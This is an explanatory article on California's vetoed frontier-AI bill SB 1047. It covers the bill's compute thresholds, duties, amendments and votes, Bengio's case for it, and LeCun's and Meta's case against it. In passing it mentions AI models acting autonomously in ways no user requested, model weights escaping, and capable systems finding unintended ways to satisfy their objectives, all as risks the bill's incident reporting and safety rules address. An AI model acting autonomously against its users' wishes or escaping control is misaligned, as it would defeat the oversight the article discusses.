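# California's SB 1047 and the dispute between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun over frontier AI risk

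## What SB 1047 would have required, and of whom

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent those models from causing mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage, or from materially helping someone else to do so. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's version the next day by 30 to 9 (FastDemocracy, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom received it on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September.

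The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator who represents San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to fall under the bill, are based there (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Two days before the Assembly vote, Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener describing the final version to reporters as a "reasonable, light-touch bill". Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means that they proposed it and worked for its passage: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

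Yoshua Bengio campaigned for the bill, and Yann LeCun opposed it. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, and LeCun, a professor at New York University and, at the time of the bill, Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Bengio had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta also opposed the bill. It releases many of its models with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Bengio and LeCun argued mostly with third parties rather than with each other.

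Much of the public argument concerned provisions the bill did not contain or no longer contained. The Assembly committee that considered the bill in June complained of "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception".

### Which models, and whose

The duties would have fallen on the developer of a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines this as a model that both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and used computing power costing more than $100 million. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, usually abbreviated FLOP, and the total used in training is the standard measure of a model's training compute. The cost figure covers only computing power, not salaries or data, and is based on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer.

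No model on the market in the summer of 2024 seems to have met this test, and Wiener was legislating for the next generation. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day were at roughly a tenth of the threshold. Its staff thought it possible but unlikely that OpenAI's GPT-4 could cause the kind of harm the bill addressed.

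From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, a department of the state executive, was to revise the operations figure every year by regulation, and the old figure would stand if the agency did nothing. The $100 million threshold could rise with inflation from 2026, but only the Legislature could make any other change to it. If the price of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, a model of that size would no longer be covered by the law, however dangerous it turned out to be, and the agency could not bring it back. The committee's staff recognised this and said that a later Legislature might have to step in. Newsom's veto centred on whether size is a sensible test of danger.

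The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data so that its weights change. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3x10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning that did not meet both thresholds ordinarily produced a "covered model derivative", a term that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer kept certain duties toward derivatives, including those held by other people.

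The committee's staff had doubts about the fine-tuning threshold from the start. They compared leaked and possibly unreliable specifications for GPT-4, which put its training data at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first number is 65 million times the second. A threshold of nearly a third of the original training compute therefore leaves the original developer responsible for a very wide range of changes that other people might make. The staff proposed letting regulators revise the threshold as evidence came in.

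The August amendments added the $10 million floor. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained its purpose in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never count as a developer, he wrote, and no agency could change that. But the drafters also put the floor into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million is not a covered model, and it is a derivative only if its maker also combines it with other software. The June draft had no such gap, and nothing in Calvin's account suggests that anyone wanted one, so it looks like a mistake. It might not have mattered much, because the duties for the original covered model included testing for what others could turn it into.

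### What counted as a critical harm

All the main duties refer to "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of four things that a covered model or its derivative causes or materially enables:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
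- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct leads to death, great bodily injury or loss of property and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definitions give no number for "mass casualties". This matters most for the weapons category, which has no alternative threshold in dollars. If a nerve-agent attack had killed eight people, a court would have had to decide whether that counted as mass casualties. The fourth category is even less precise, although it is limited to harms of comparable severity to those in the other three.

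The bill excludes three kinds of harm from the list. The first is harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. The second is harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to what that software could do. The third is harm that does not stem from the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

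The first exclusion replaced a broader comparison in earlier versions of the bill, which counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee objected that a robot's stabbing spree might not count under that wording, since its maker could as easily have used a knife, so it narrowed the comparison to public information. The word "ordinary" was added in August. Calvin's example was a model that combines obscure virology papers into a recipe for a bioweapon. The papers are all public, but an ordinary person could not combine them that way, so the harm would still count.

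### What the developer had to do

The duties follow roughly the order in which a company builds a model and sells it. The first group applied before training began.

The bill would have required the developer to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with cybersecurity appropriate to the risk. These protections had to account for "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with sophisticated skills and significant resources. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping the training, the model and every derivative that the developer itself controlled. This duty did not cover copies on other people's machines, which matters a great deal in the argument about open weights. Before a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

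The bill's central requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The developer would have had to set out protections that, if carried out, would meet its duty of reasonable care, and describe how it would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to explain how those tests dealt with later modification by others, including use of the model to build another dangerous model, and state the conditions that would trigger a full shutdown. The commitments had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was keeping them. The developer would have had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish it with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have seen the full version on request.

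The bill prescribed almost nothing about which tests to run or which results to treat as alarming. Each company would have written its own protocol. This made the bill lighter than it first looks, since a developer that already had such a policy could have started from it, and the committee's staff argued that the risk assessments resembled what the laboratories said they were already doing. But the company would have been legally required to follow its protocol as written and to publish a new version within 30 days of any material change.

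The next group of duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. They would therefore have covered a company that kept a model off the market but used it to write the company's own software. The developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

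The bill's one outright prohibition barred a developer from releasing or using a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Earlier versions had told developers to "refrain" from release in such a case. The Assembly committee consulted a dictionary and concluded that the verb might require only an effort at self-restraint, so it amended the clause into a plain ban. The bill's definitions do not cover what makes a risk unreasonable. The final text also dropped an earlier clause that told developers not to begin training if such a risk remained, so the bill as passed banned no one from training a model of any size.

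SB 1047 would not have required any official to approve a model in advance. From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It would also have had to send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first would have been due within 30 days of the model's release or first use. Each statement would have had to cover the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the chance that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

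The developer would have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having grounds for a reasonable belief that one had happened. An incident could be a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls around it, or its unauthorized use to cause a critical harm. Each would have counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

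The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over violations, with civil penalties that increased with the cost of the model's training compute. Its duties would not have applied to a developer's work under a contract with a federal agency where they strictly conflicted with that contract, an exemption relevant to defence contractors.

### Cloud companies, employees and the Board

Part of the bill would have applied to people who never train a model. Anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second would have had to check customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how they were paying and what the computing was for, assess whether they meant to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the resources the customer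 was using. Running without interruption at full speed, a cluster at the threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, so the rules would have applied to clusters that could train a covered model in weeks.

The bill would have protected employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be a covered model. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give monthly updates to the person who complained.

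SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The Governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the remaining two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have made the industry seat harder to fill. Each year, the Board would have decided whether to approve the Government Operations Agency's updated compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risk, but it would have had no power over individual models. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for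 researchers, but that part would have taken effect only if the Legislature funded it.

### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, dated from 7 February to 3 September 2024. An objection that was accurate in May may not be accurate for the bill that Newsom received. The table gives the wording of the central duty at each stage and the main changes around it.

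| Text of (2024) | What the developer had to show | Which models | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 20 March | Before training, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability (a "positive safety determination"), or else adopt safeguards | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance; no dollar figure | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology; certification under penalty of perjury |
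| 8, 16 and 30 April, 16 May | Same standard; the determination becomes a "limited duty exemption" | Same | Same |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same |
| 20 June and 3 July | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk of critical harm; no exemption for anyone | Adds fine-tunes of 3x10^25 operations | Five-member Board above the Division; outside audits from 2028 |
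| 19 and 22 August, enrolled 3 September | "Reasonable care" | Adds the $10 million floor for fine-tunes | Division and perjury clause gone; nine-member Board; reports to the Attorney General; audits from 2026 |

The spring version of SB 1047 would have required developers to make safety determinations before training a model, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's client summary written soon after Wiener introduced the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains how this would have worked. The bill defined a "hazardous capability" as the capacity to enable harms much like the critical harms in later versions. A developer that could reasonably rule out such a capability, allowing for a safety margin and for later modification by others, would have certified this under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the other duties.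 A developer that could not do so would have had to adopt a protocol, a shutdown capability and other safeguards before training, and to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained. An April version of the bill renamed the determination but kept the same test.

The California Chamber of Commerce criticized this as a catch-22, because a company cannot test a model that does not yet exist. That is a valid criticism of the exemption. The Chamber also claimed that the bill would prevent the training of frontier models altogether. That does not follow, because a company without the exemption could generally still train a model under the safeguards.

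The 5 June text softened the test to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The new wording narrowed the bill, as MultiState noted in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, and so did the $100 million condition added in the same text. Two weeks later the Assembly committee removed the exemption. Its staff thought it made little sense to call models above a certain size inherently risky and then excuse some of them. Under the amended bill, every developer of a covered model would have had to write a protocol and assess the risks.

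In August the bill's standard became "reasonable care", which in negligence law means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Earlier versions required developers to conclude that a model lacked certain capabilities or posed no unreasonable risk. The new standard applied to the developer's conduct, so a company could meet it and still be wrong about its model. Calvin said the change was made because models behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. The August amendments also moved the deadline for the detailed record of tests from before training to before release, and dropped a rule that would have required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices.

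Anthropic had a large part in the August amendments. In a July letter, it had told legislators that it would support the bill if they made changes that included dropping the Frontier Model Division and confining enforcement largely to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. The August text dropped the division and went a good way toward limiting enforcement as Anthropic had asked. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who followed the bill closely, credited Anthropic with much of the final round of amendments, although Calvin's overview mentions only conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Newsom that the amendments had made the bill much better and that, in the company's view, its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", according to a news report republished by the site techyes.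 This fell short of the plain support the July letter had offered, but OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill.

The August changes weakened enforcement, as observers commonly note, but made some other requirements stricter. The legislative digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the August text moved the start of compulsory audits up from 2028 to 2026, a change Calvin's list does not mention. It also required developers to publish protocols and audit reports that would have gone to the Division under the earlier text.

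The concessions did not win the bill more votes. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it 9 to 0 in April, according to LegiScan's history of the bill (2024), and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Two Assembly committees then approved it, 8 to 0 on 18 June and 9 to 1 on 2 July. In the final Senate vote, nine senators voted no, up from one in May, even though the bill was now milder. The most likely explanation is that the companies and their allies had spent the summer campaigning against it.

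### Three models under the final definitions

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with 2x10^26 operations. Both figures exceed the bill's thresholds, so the model would be covered and all the duties above would apply, starting before training.

If a second company trained a model for $60 million, the model would not be covered because it would not meet the cost condition. That would hold even if computing had become so cheap that $60 million bought 2x10^26 operations. The company would have no duties under the bill as a developer, though its employees could still report a danger of critical harm if the company also had a covered model or worked as a contractor for someone who did.

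The third case is a start-up that spends $12 million fine-tuning the first company's model. That exceeds the $10 million minimum, so the start-up's status depends on how many operations it uses. At the first company's price of $75 million for every 10^26 operations, $12 million buys 1.6x10^25, about half of the 3x10^25 required. The fine-tuned model is therefore a covered model derivative. The start-up is not a developer and has no duties under the bill, but the first company must still have taken reasonable care to prevent derivatives like this one from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The first company need not be able to shut down the start-up's copy, because it does not control that copy. The start-up would have to spend $22.5 million at the same price to reach the threshold. If the price fell to $40 million for every 10^26 operations, the same $12 million would buy exactly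 3x10^25. The start-up would then become the developer of a new covered model and would have to write a protocol before it began fine-tuning.

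## Bengio's case for the bill

Bengio backed SB 1047 from the day Wiener introduced it. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a February 2024 press release from Wiener's office, he called the bill "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators". His praise was qualified, because he had recommended more than the bill contained.

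Bengio set out his reasons in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of the two legislative chambers on 7 August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. He signed it with Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a standard textbook on AI. He made his case again on 15 August in a Fortune article, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). The article replied to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), who had argued in the same magazine on 6 August that the bill, though well meant, would damage American AI development.

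Bengio also signed a longer letter to Newsom, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues. It has about eighty signatories, nearly half of them doctoral students. The signatories said they held differing views about the bill and its risks but all wanted Newsom to sign it, so the letter shows what Bengio was willing to endorse, not how he would have worded it himself.

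Fortune disclosed in a note under Bengio's article that Wiener's office had facilitated it, but did not say whether this meant an introduction to an editor, help with the drafting, or something else. The article repeats much of the 7 August letter in nearly the same words, so the two are better read as one campaign than as independent statements. Still, Bengio had already published most of the reasoning on his own website in July, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. On the other side, TIME reported that Li's start-up had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was among the bill's harshest critics.

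The letter of 7 August and the article both defend the July text, which included "reasonable assurance" and a Frontier Model Division. In the article, Bengio hoped for "additional key amendments" to meet industry's main concerns, and Wiener's side announced the August amendments the same day. The academics wrote later, when the bill required "reasonable care" instead.

### From uncertain harm to a state law

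Bengio and colleagues admitted that nobody knew the exact nature or timing of the risks, but thought them "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary. They thought some could arrive within years. They were concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of weapons, made worse by AI agents that act without human direction.

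Bengio gives his reasons in his July essay. He puts the burden of proof on people who say there is nothing to worry about, arguing that if an outcome would be bad enough, a society should want very strong evidence against it before it relaxes. He thinks the usual reassurances fall far short of that. He also argues that laws and regulators take years to set up, so a government that waits for certainty will probably be late. He cites a December 2023 survey, in which the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction, to show that the risk is not vanishingly small. He concedes that such polls cannot drive policy alone.

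The 5% figure supports AI safety in general more than it supports SB 1047. It concerns extinction, while the bill's threshold was mass casualties or $500 million of damage, from models larger than any then on sale. Someone could accept the 5% and still doubt that the next generation of models needed a law, or think extinction absurd but a $500 million cyberattack quite likely. The four professors appealed to their expertise, but expertise can't settle the matter either, because LeCun has the same prize as Bengio and disagrees with him. Bengio mentions in the essay his many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", whose views on some of these issues are very different.

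Bengio did not expect companies to deal with the danger on their own. He told TIME by email that they were "locked in their race for market share and profit maximization". In the essay he treats catastrophic risk as an externality, a harm that falls mostly on people other than those who profit from causing it. He also argues that when a risk is this uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time.

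Russell and colleagues describe how competition makes this worse. If one company holds a model back for three months of testing and its rival does not, the careful company loses customers and the public gains little, because the rival's model is already on the market. A rule that binds both companies removes that disadvantage, which is what Bengio meant when he wrote that the law would "level the competitive playing field". This is the strongest part of his case, since it holds even if every company means well. However, the law would have applied only to companies that do business in California. The four professors thought it absurd to expect large developers to give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests, and they were probably right, but a foreign laboratory with no business in the state would not have had to change anything.

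Bengio also argued that AI companies' existing safety promises should become law. Leading developers had made commitments to the White House and at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul text, as Russell and colleagues quote it, developers promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to check whether their models were approaching it. If they could not reduce the risk, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That goes further than the final SB 1047, which banned release but not training.

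This put some of the bill's opponents in an awkward position. Meta and OpenAI both opposed the bill, though Encode AI (2025), the later name of one of its sponsors, lists them among the companies that had made voluntary commitments. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who signed the academics' letter, ran the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. After the veto, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* that the only reasonable interpretation of the lobbying was that the companies "believe they should play by their own rules".

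A company can sincerely intend to test its models and still not want a court to decide, after a disaster, whether the tests were good enough. It may also want to be able to revise its promises when circumstances change, which it could not do with a statute. The companies' commitments show that they found the bill's main duties neither strange nor unworkable. But the commitments don't settle how those duties should be enforced, and Anthropic, for one, had asked legislators to narrow the bill's enforcement provisions.

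Bengio and his three co-signatories would have preferred a federal law, but they saw that Congress was gridlocked and that the Supreme Court had just ended "Chevron deference", the doctrine under which judges accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without it, agencies would find it harder to apply old laws to AI. California had moved first on green energy and consumer privacy, and the four thought it could do so again. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that the federal government, not a state, should handle national security risks such as the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable view of who has the expertise, since the federal government holds the classified knowledge. But it does little to answer Bengio, who also preferred federal action and was asking what to do in its absence. Fortune reported that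 eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill.

Bengio was least persuasive in his reply to Li on smaller developers. She had written that the bill would harm those "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants". He answered that it covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. That addresses the direct burden, but Li was also worried about indirect harm. Heise's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* summarises her argument that large developers will become more cautious about sharing their work if they must answer for other people's misuse and build in a shutdown switch. A small company that depends on their models could suffer even if the bill placed no duties on it. Bengio did discuss open release in his article, pointing out that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled and that nobody can take back a model once it is released.

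### The bare minimum, and who grades the homework

Both August texts call the bill a "bare minimum" for effective regulation, and Bengio and colleagues listed what it lacked. It had no licensing regime, under which only approved companies could build large models, and it did not require companies to get an agency's permission before training or releasing one. It did not impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it has been. It also relied on companies to assess their own risks.

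The last item is hard to reconcile with the best-known phrase in the Fortune article. Bengio writes there that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework", but one paragraph earlier he recommends the bill because "it relies on model developers to make self-assessments of risk".

The two can be partly reconciled, though the resulting position is weaker than the slogan suggests. Bengio's full complaint was about companies that grade themselves and then "simply put out nice-sounding assurances", so he seems to have objected to grades that had no consequences. Under SB 1047 a company would still have chosen the tests and judged the results, but it would have had to do so in writing and follow a published protocol. The Attorney General could have read the full version and sued.

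The bill's outside audits seem to be the fuller answer, but none of the three texts mentions them, possibly because at the time Bengio wrote, they were not due until 2028. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the auditor would have certified a report assessing the developer's compliance, listing any failures and recommending improvements.

The audits would have been a limited check. The developer would have hired the auditor, and because the audits were annual and did not have to come before a release, a model could have been on sale for months before an outsider examined the work behind it. An auditor could easily have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol, since the bill required the protocol to be specific enough for that. Judging whether the protocol was adequate would have been much harder. The bill tied the protocol to reasonable care, so a conscientious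 auditor would have had to judge its quality, but in 2024 there was no settled standard for doing so, and the bill left the approval of rules for auditors to a new state board.

California was still working out how to audit AI systems two years later. In September 2026, according to CIO Dive, Newsom signed one law on how independent organisations may verify AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Expecting a working profession of AI auditors by January 2026 was probably optimistic.

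The outside check the four professors singled out was whistleblower protection. They cited employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some frontier companies and wrote that nobody should blindly trust a company's promise to put safety first. An employee who has seen how a company assesses its own safety is in some ways a better check than an annual auditor, but only if the employee is willing to come forward.

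Bengio wanted more than SB 1047 required. In the July essay he suggested that regulators could draw on private non-profit organisations that compete to design better tests, and that governments could force AI companies to seat independent scientists and civil society on their boards. In Fortune he wrote that a democratic process should decide when the risks of an open model outweigh its benefits. Russell and colleagues acknowledged that under the bill companies "would still make these decisions alone" and would answer for them afterwards. "Bare minimum" was therefore a fair description of the bill by Bengio's standards, while opponents who called it sweeping were judging it by a preference for lighter regulation.

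### Aircraft, medicines and sandwich shops

Bengio's favourite argument from precedent is that other dangerous products already face safety rules. The Fortune article lists pharmaceuticals, aerospace, food, cars, electrical appliances and building codes. The 7 August letter says that AI systems which could pose catastrophic risks face fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers".

The line was probably true in California in 2024 as a count of rules written for the purpose, but it is less telling than it sounds. A health inspector knows what temperature a refrigerator should run at and can measure it, and aircraft engineers know how much load a wing must bear and how to test one until it breaks. Regulators in each of these industries can say in advance what counts as a pass, usually because many earlier failures have shown what goes wrong. The harms in SB 1047 had no such record,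 and no one could name a test that a model must pass to be safe. A general-purpose model also has no stated use, unlike a drug. In an email about the spring draft, published by Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), the AI policy writer Dean Ball made the related point that it is very hard to guarantee that nobody will misuse a general-purpose tool.

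Bengio accepts much of this criticism. In the abstract of *Why and how to regulate Frontier AI?*, a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, he conceded that the science of AI safety "is still nascent" and cannot yet give strong assurances. Unlike his critics, he concludes that if nobody knows the right tests, the law should not prescribe any, and should give companies a reason to invest in finding them. Russell and colleagues similarly argued that a standard of reasonable care can rise as methods improve, and rejected the view that the science must mature before the law requires any evaluation.

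The history of drug regulation gives some support to the argument that rules can come before good tests and help to produce them. American law began to require evidence of a new drug's safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, and the modern system of clinical trials developed largely under legal pressure. But the 1938 law required companies to submit their evidence to the government before they could sell a drug, and SB 1047 had no similar requirement.

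Two of Bengio's own examples support a stricter bill than the one he was defending. The essay cites thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, as an example of what drug companies did before the Food and Drug Administration existed. The agency did exist by then, and one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market by refusing to approve it, which makes the case a good argument for requiring prior permission. The 7 August letter cites Boeing as a warning of what happens when regulators relax their rules and allow self-regulation. People usually mean the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. The professors had commended SB 1047 near the start of the same letter, though, for relying on company self-assessments.

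Bengio's comparisons support the general claim that dangerous products need binding rules, but they do not support SB 1047's particular rules, which were lighter than any of the regulatory systems he named and rested on much less knowledge.

### If the risk is science fiction

Ball had described parts of the spring draft as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law", and in their 7 August letter the professors attributed a similar charge to AI investors. They replied that if the risks are fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for mitigating them, and that if the risks turn out to be real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared.

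The first half of the dilemma works well against a fear of lawsuits over disasters. A company that is certain its model cannot help cause a mass-casualty attack should be certain that nobody will ever sue it over one. But the protocol, test records, audits and yearly signed statement would have cost money even if nothing went wrong. Ball's complaint about the earlier draft was partly about the "extensive documentation" under penalty of perjury. The dilemma was also weaker on the day the professors used it than eight days later, when Wiener's side announced the amendments. Under the July text, the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe, a power that the August amendments removed, according to a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz in Marcus's *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*.

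The dilemma leaves out how the cost of compliance compares with the risk it reduces. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs a developer $2 million a year. The money is well spent if it lowers the yearly chance of $500 million in damage, the smallest amount that counted as a critical harm, by at least 0.4 percentage points. If the harm would also kill many people, a much smaller reduction is enough. If the true risk is zero, the developer wastes the $2 million and whatever it loses by delaying a harmless model or never releasing it.

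The $2 million is not a great burden for a company that spends more than $100 million on computing for one model, and Bengio could reasonably call it cheap insurance. But insurance against something impossible is still a waste, so the dilemma still depends on how probable the danger is. It also depends on the safeguards working if the danger were real, and nobody could be sure of that when companies write their own protocols.

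### After the veto

Bengio still supported the bill after the August amendments. He told Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also signed the academics' letter, that passing it would "show that you can continue having innovation while forcing some safety precautions".

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Fortune (2024) reported that he instead wanted a group of researchers led by Li, to whom Bengio had replied in August, to work on the question. The supporters' official responses to the veto contain no comment from Bengio. Wiener's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, mentions Bengio's Fortune article and quotes Hinton. The sponsors' release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists Bengio among the experts available for interview.

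In the December NeurIPS abstract, Bengio made the same case without naming the bill. He argued that regulation would protect the public and stop the market from rewarding the least careful laboratories. He also argued that a serious accident could set off an expensive backlash against AI as a whole, a point only touched on in the August texts' remarks about public confidence. In July 2025 he endorsed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill, and described it as a step too.

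## The case against the bill made by LeCun and by Meta

Meta and its chief AI scientist, LeCun, both opposed SB 1047, but they gave different reasons. LeCun thought the bill's supporters had misjudged how soon AI could become dangerous. Meta told legislators that it shared the bill's aims but complained that there was not yet an agreed way to test a model for safety.

### LeCun's posts

In June 2024 LeCun asked on X whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who favoured the bill, reported this in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). The article also quotes an undated post, from mid-August at the latest, in which LeCun argued that start-ups and university research on large models both depend on open-source AI. He added that Meta would be fine but AI start-ups "will just die".

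In a post on 12 July, LeCun called the regulation "ignominious" and recommended an argument against it by Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research group. He predicted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" and slow or stop innovation (post reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

Start-ups and universities build on open models trained by large companies. If the bill frightened those companies out of releasing them, people who cannot afford to train their own would have little to work with. The forecast therefore depends on whether developers would really have stopped releasing open models. LeCun did not claim that his employer was in danger. A law that eliminated small competitors might even have helped Meta, so the post about start-ups is hard to read as a defence of the company's profits. However,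 Meta had made open models central to its strategy, and LeCun was their best-known advocate.

More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Newsom on 9 September, urging him to sign the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied in a post the day after the endorsement that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed their inexperience, their "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be", and their overestimates of their employers' lead.

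LeCun's criticism fits the employees who signed the letter better than it fits Hinton, although VentureBeat presented it as a clash between the two men. Hinton had left Google the year before, so he had no employer whose lead he could overestimate, and neither he nor Bengio was inexperienced. LeCun may well have been right about some of the signatories, but his criticism does not explain why Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, disagreed with him.

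### The view of AI behind the posts

LeCun had set out his reasons at greater length in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and in interviews, including one with podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024. He thinks large language models, which write by predicting one token at a time, are useful but will not reach human-level intelligence, because they lack lasting memory and a working model of the physical world, and cannot properly reason or plan.

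LeCun argues that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting in the world, and that text cannot replace this. He told Fridman that a large language model trains on about 10^13 tokens, or 2x10^13 bytes, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the model.

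The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them. Most of what the eye takes in repeats what it took in a moment earlier, while text is already a selection of what people found worth recording. People blind from birth also have human-level intelligence without any visual data.

He also argues that errors build up. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1-e)^n. With e at 1%, a 100-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can never notice one and go back. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the second is false for a model that can check its own work.

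LeCun proposes replacing language models with a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that best meets a set of objectives. Some of these objectives would be fixed by design, so the machine could not change them by learning. Safety would come from limits that engineers wrote into the objectives and improved from one version to the next. This is a reasonable research programme, but nobody had built such a machine. LeCun treats writing the objectives as ordinary engineering. Bengio's side worries about this step most, because it is hard to write an objective that captures what people want and continues to do so when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy it.

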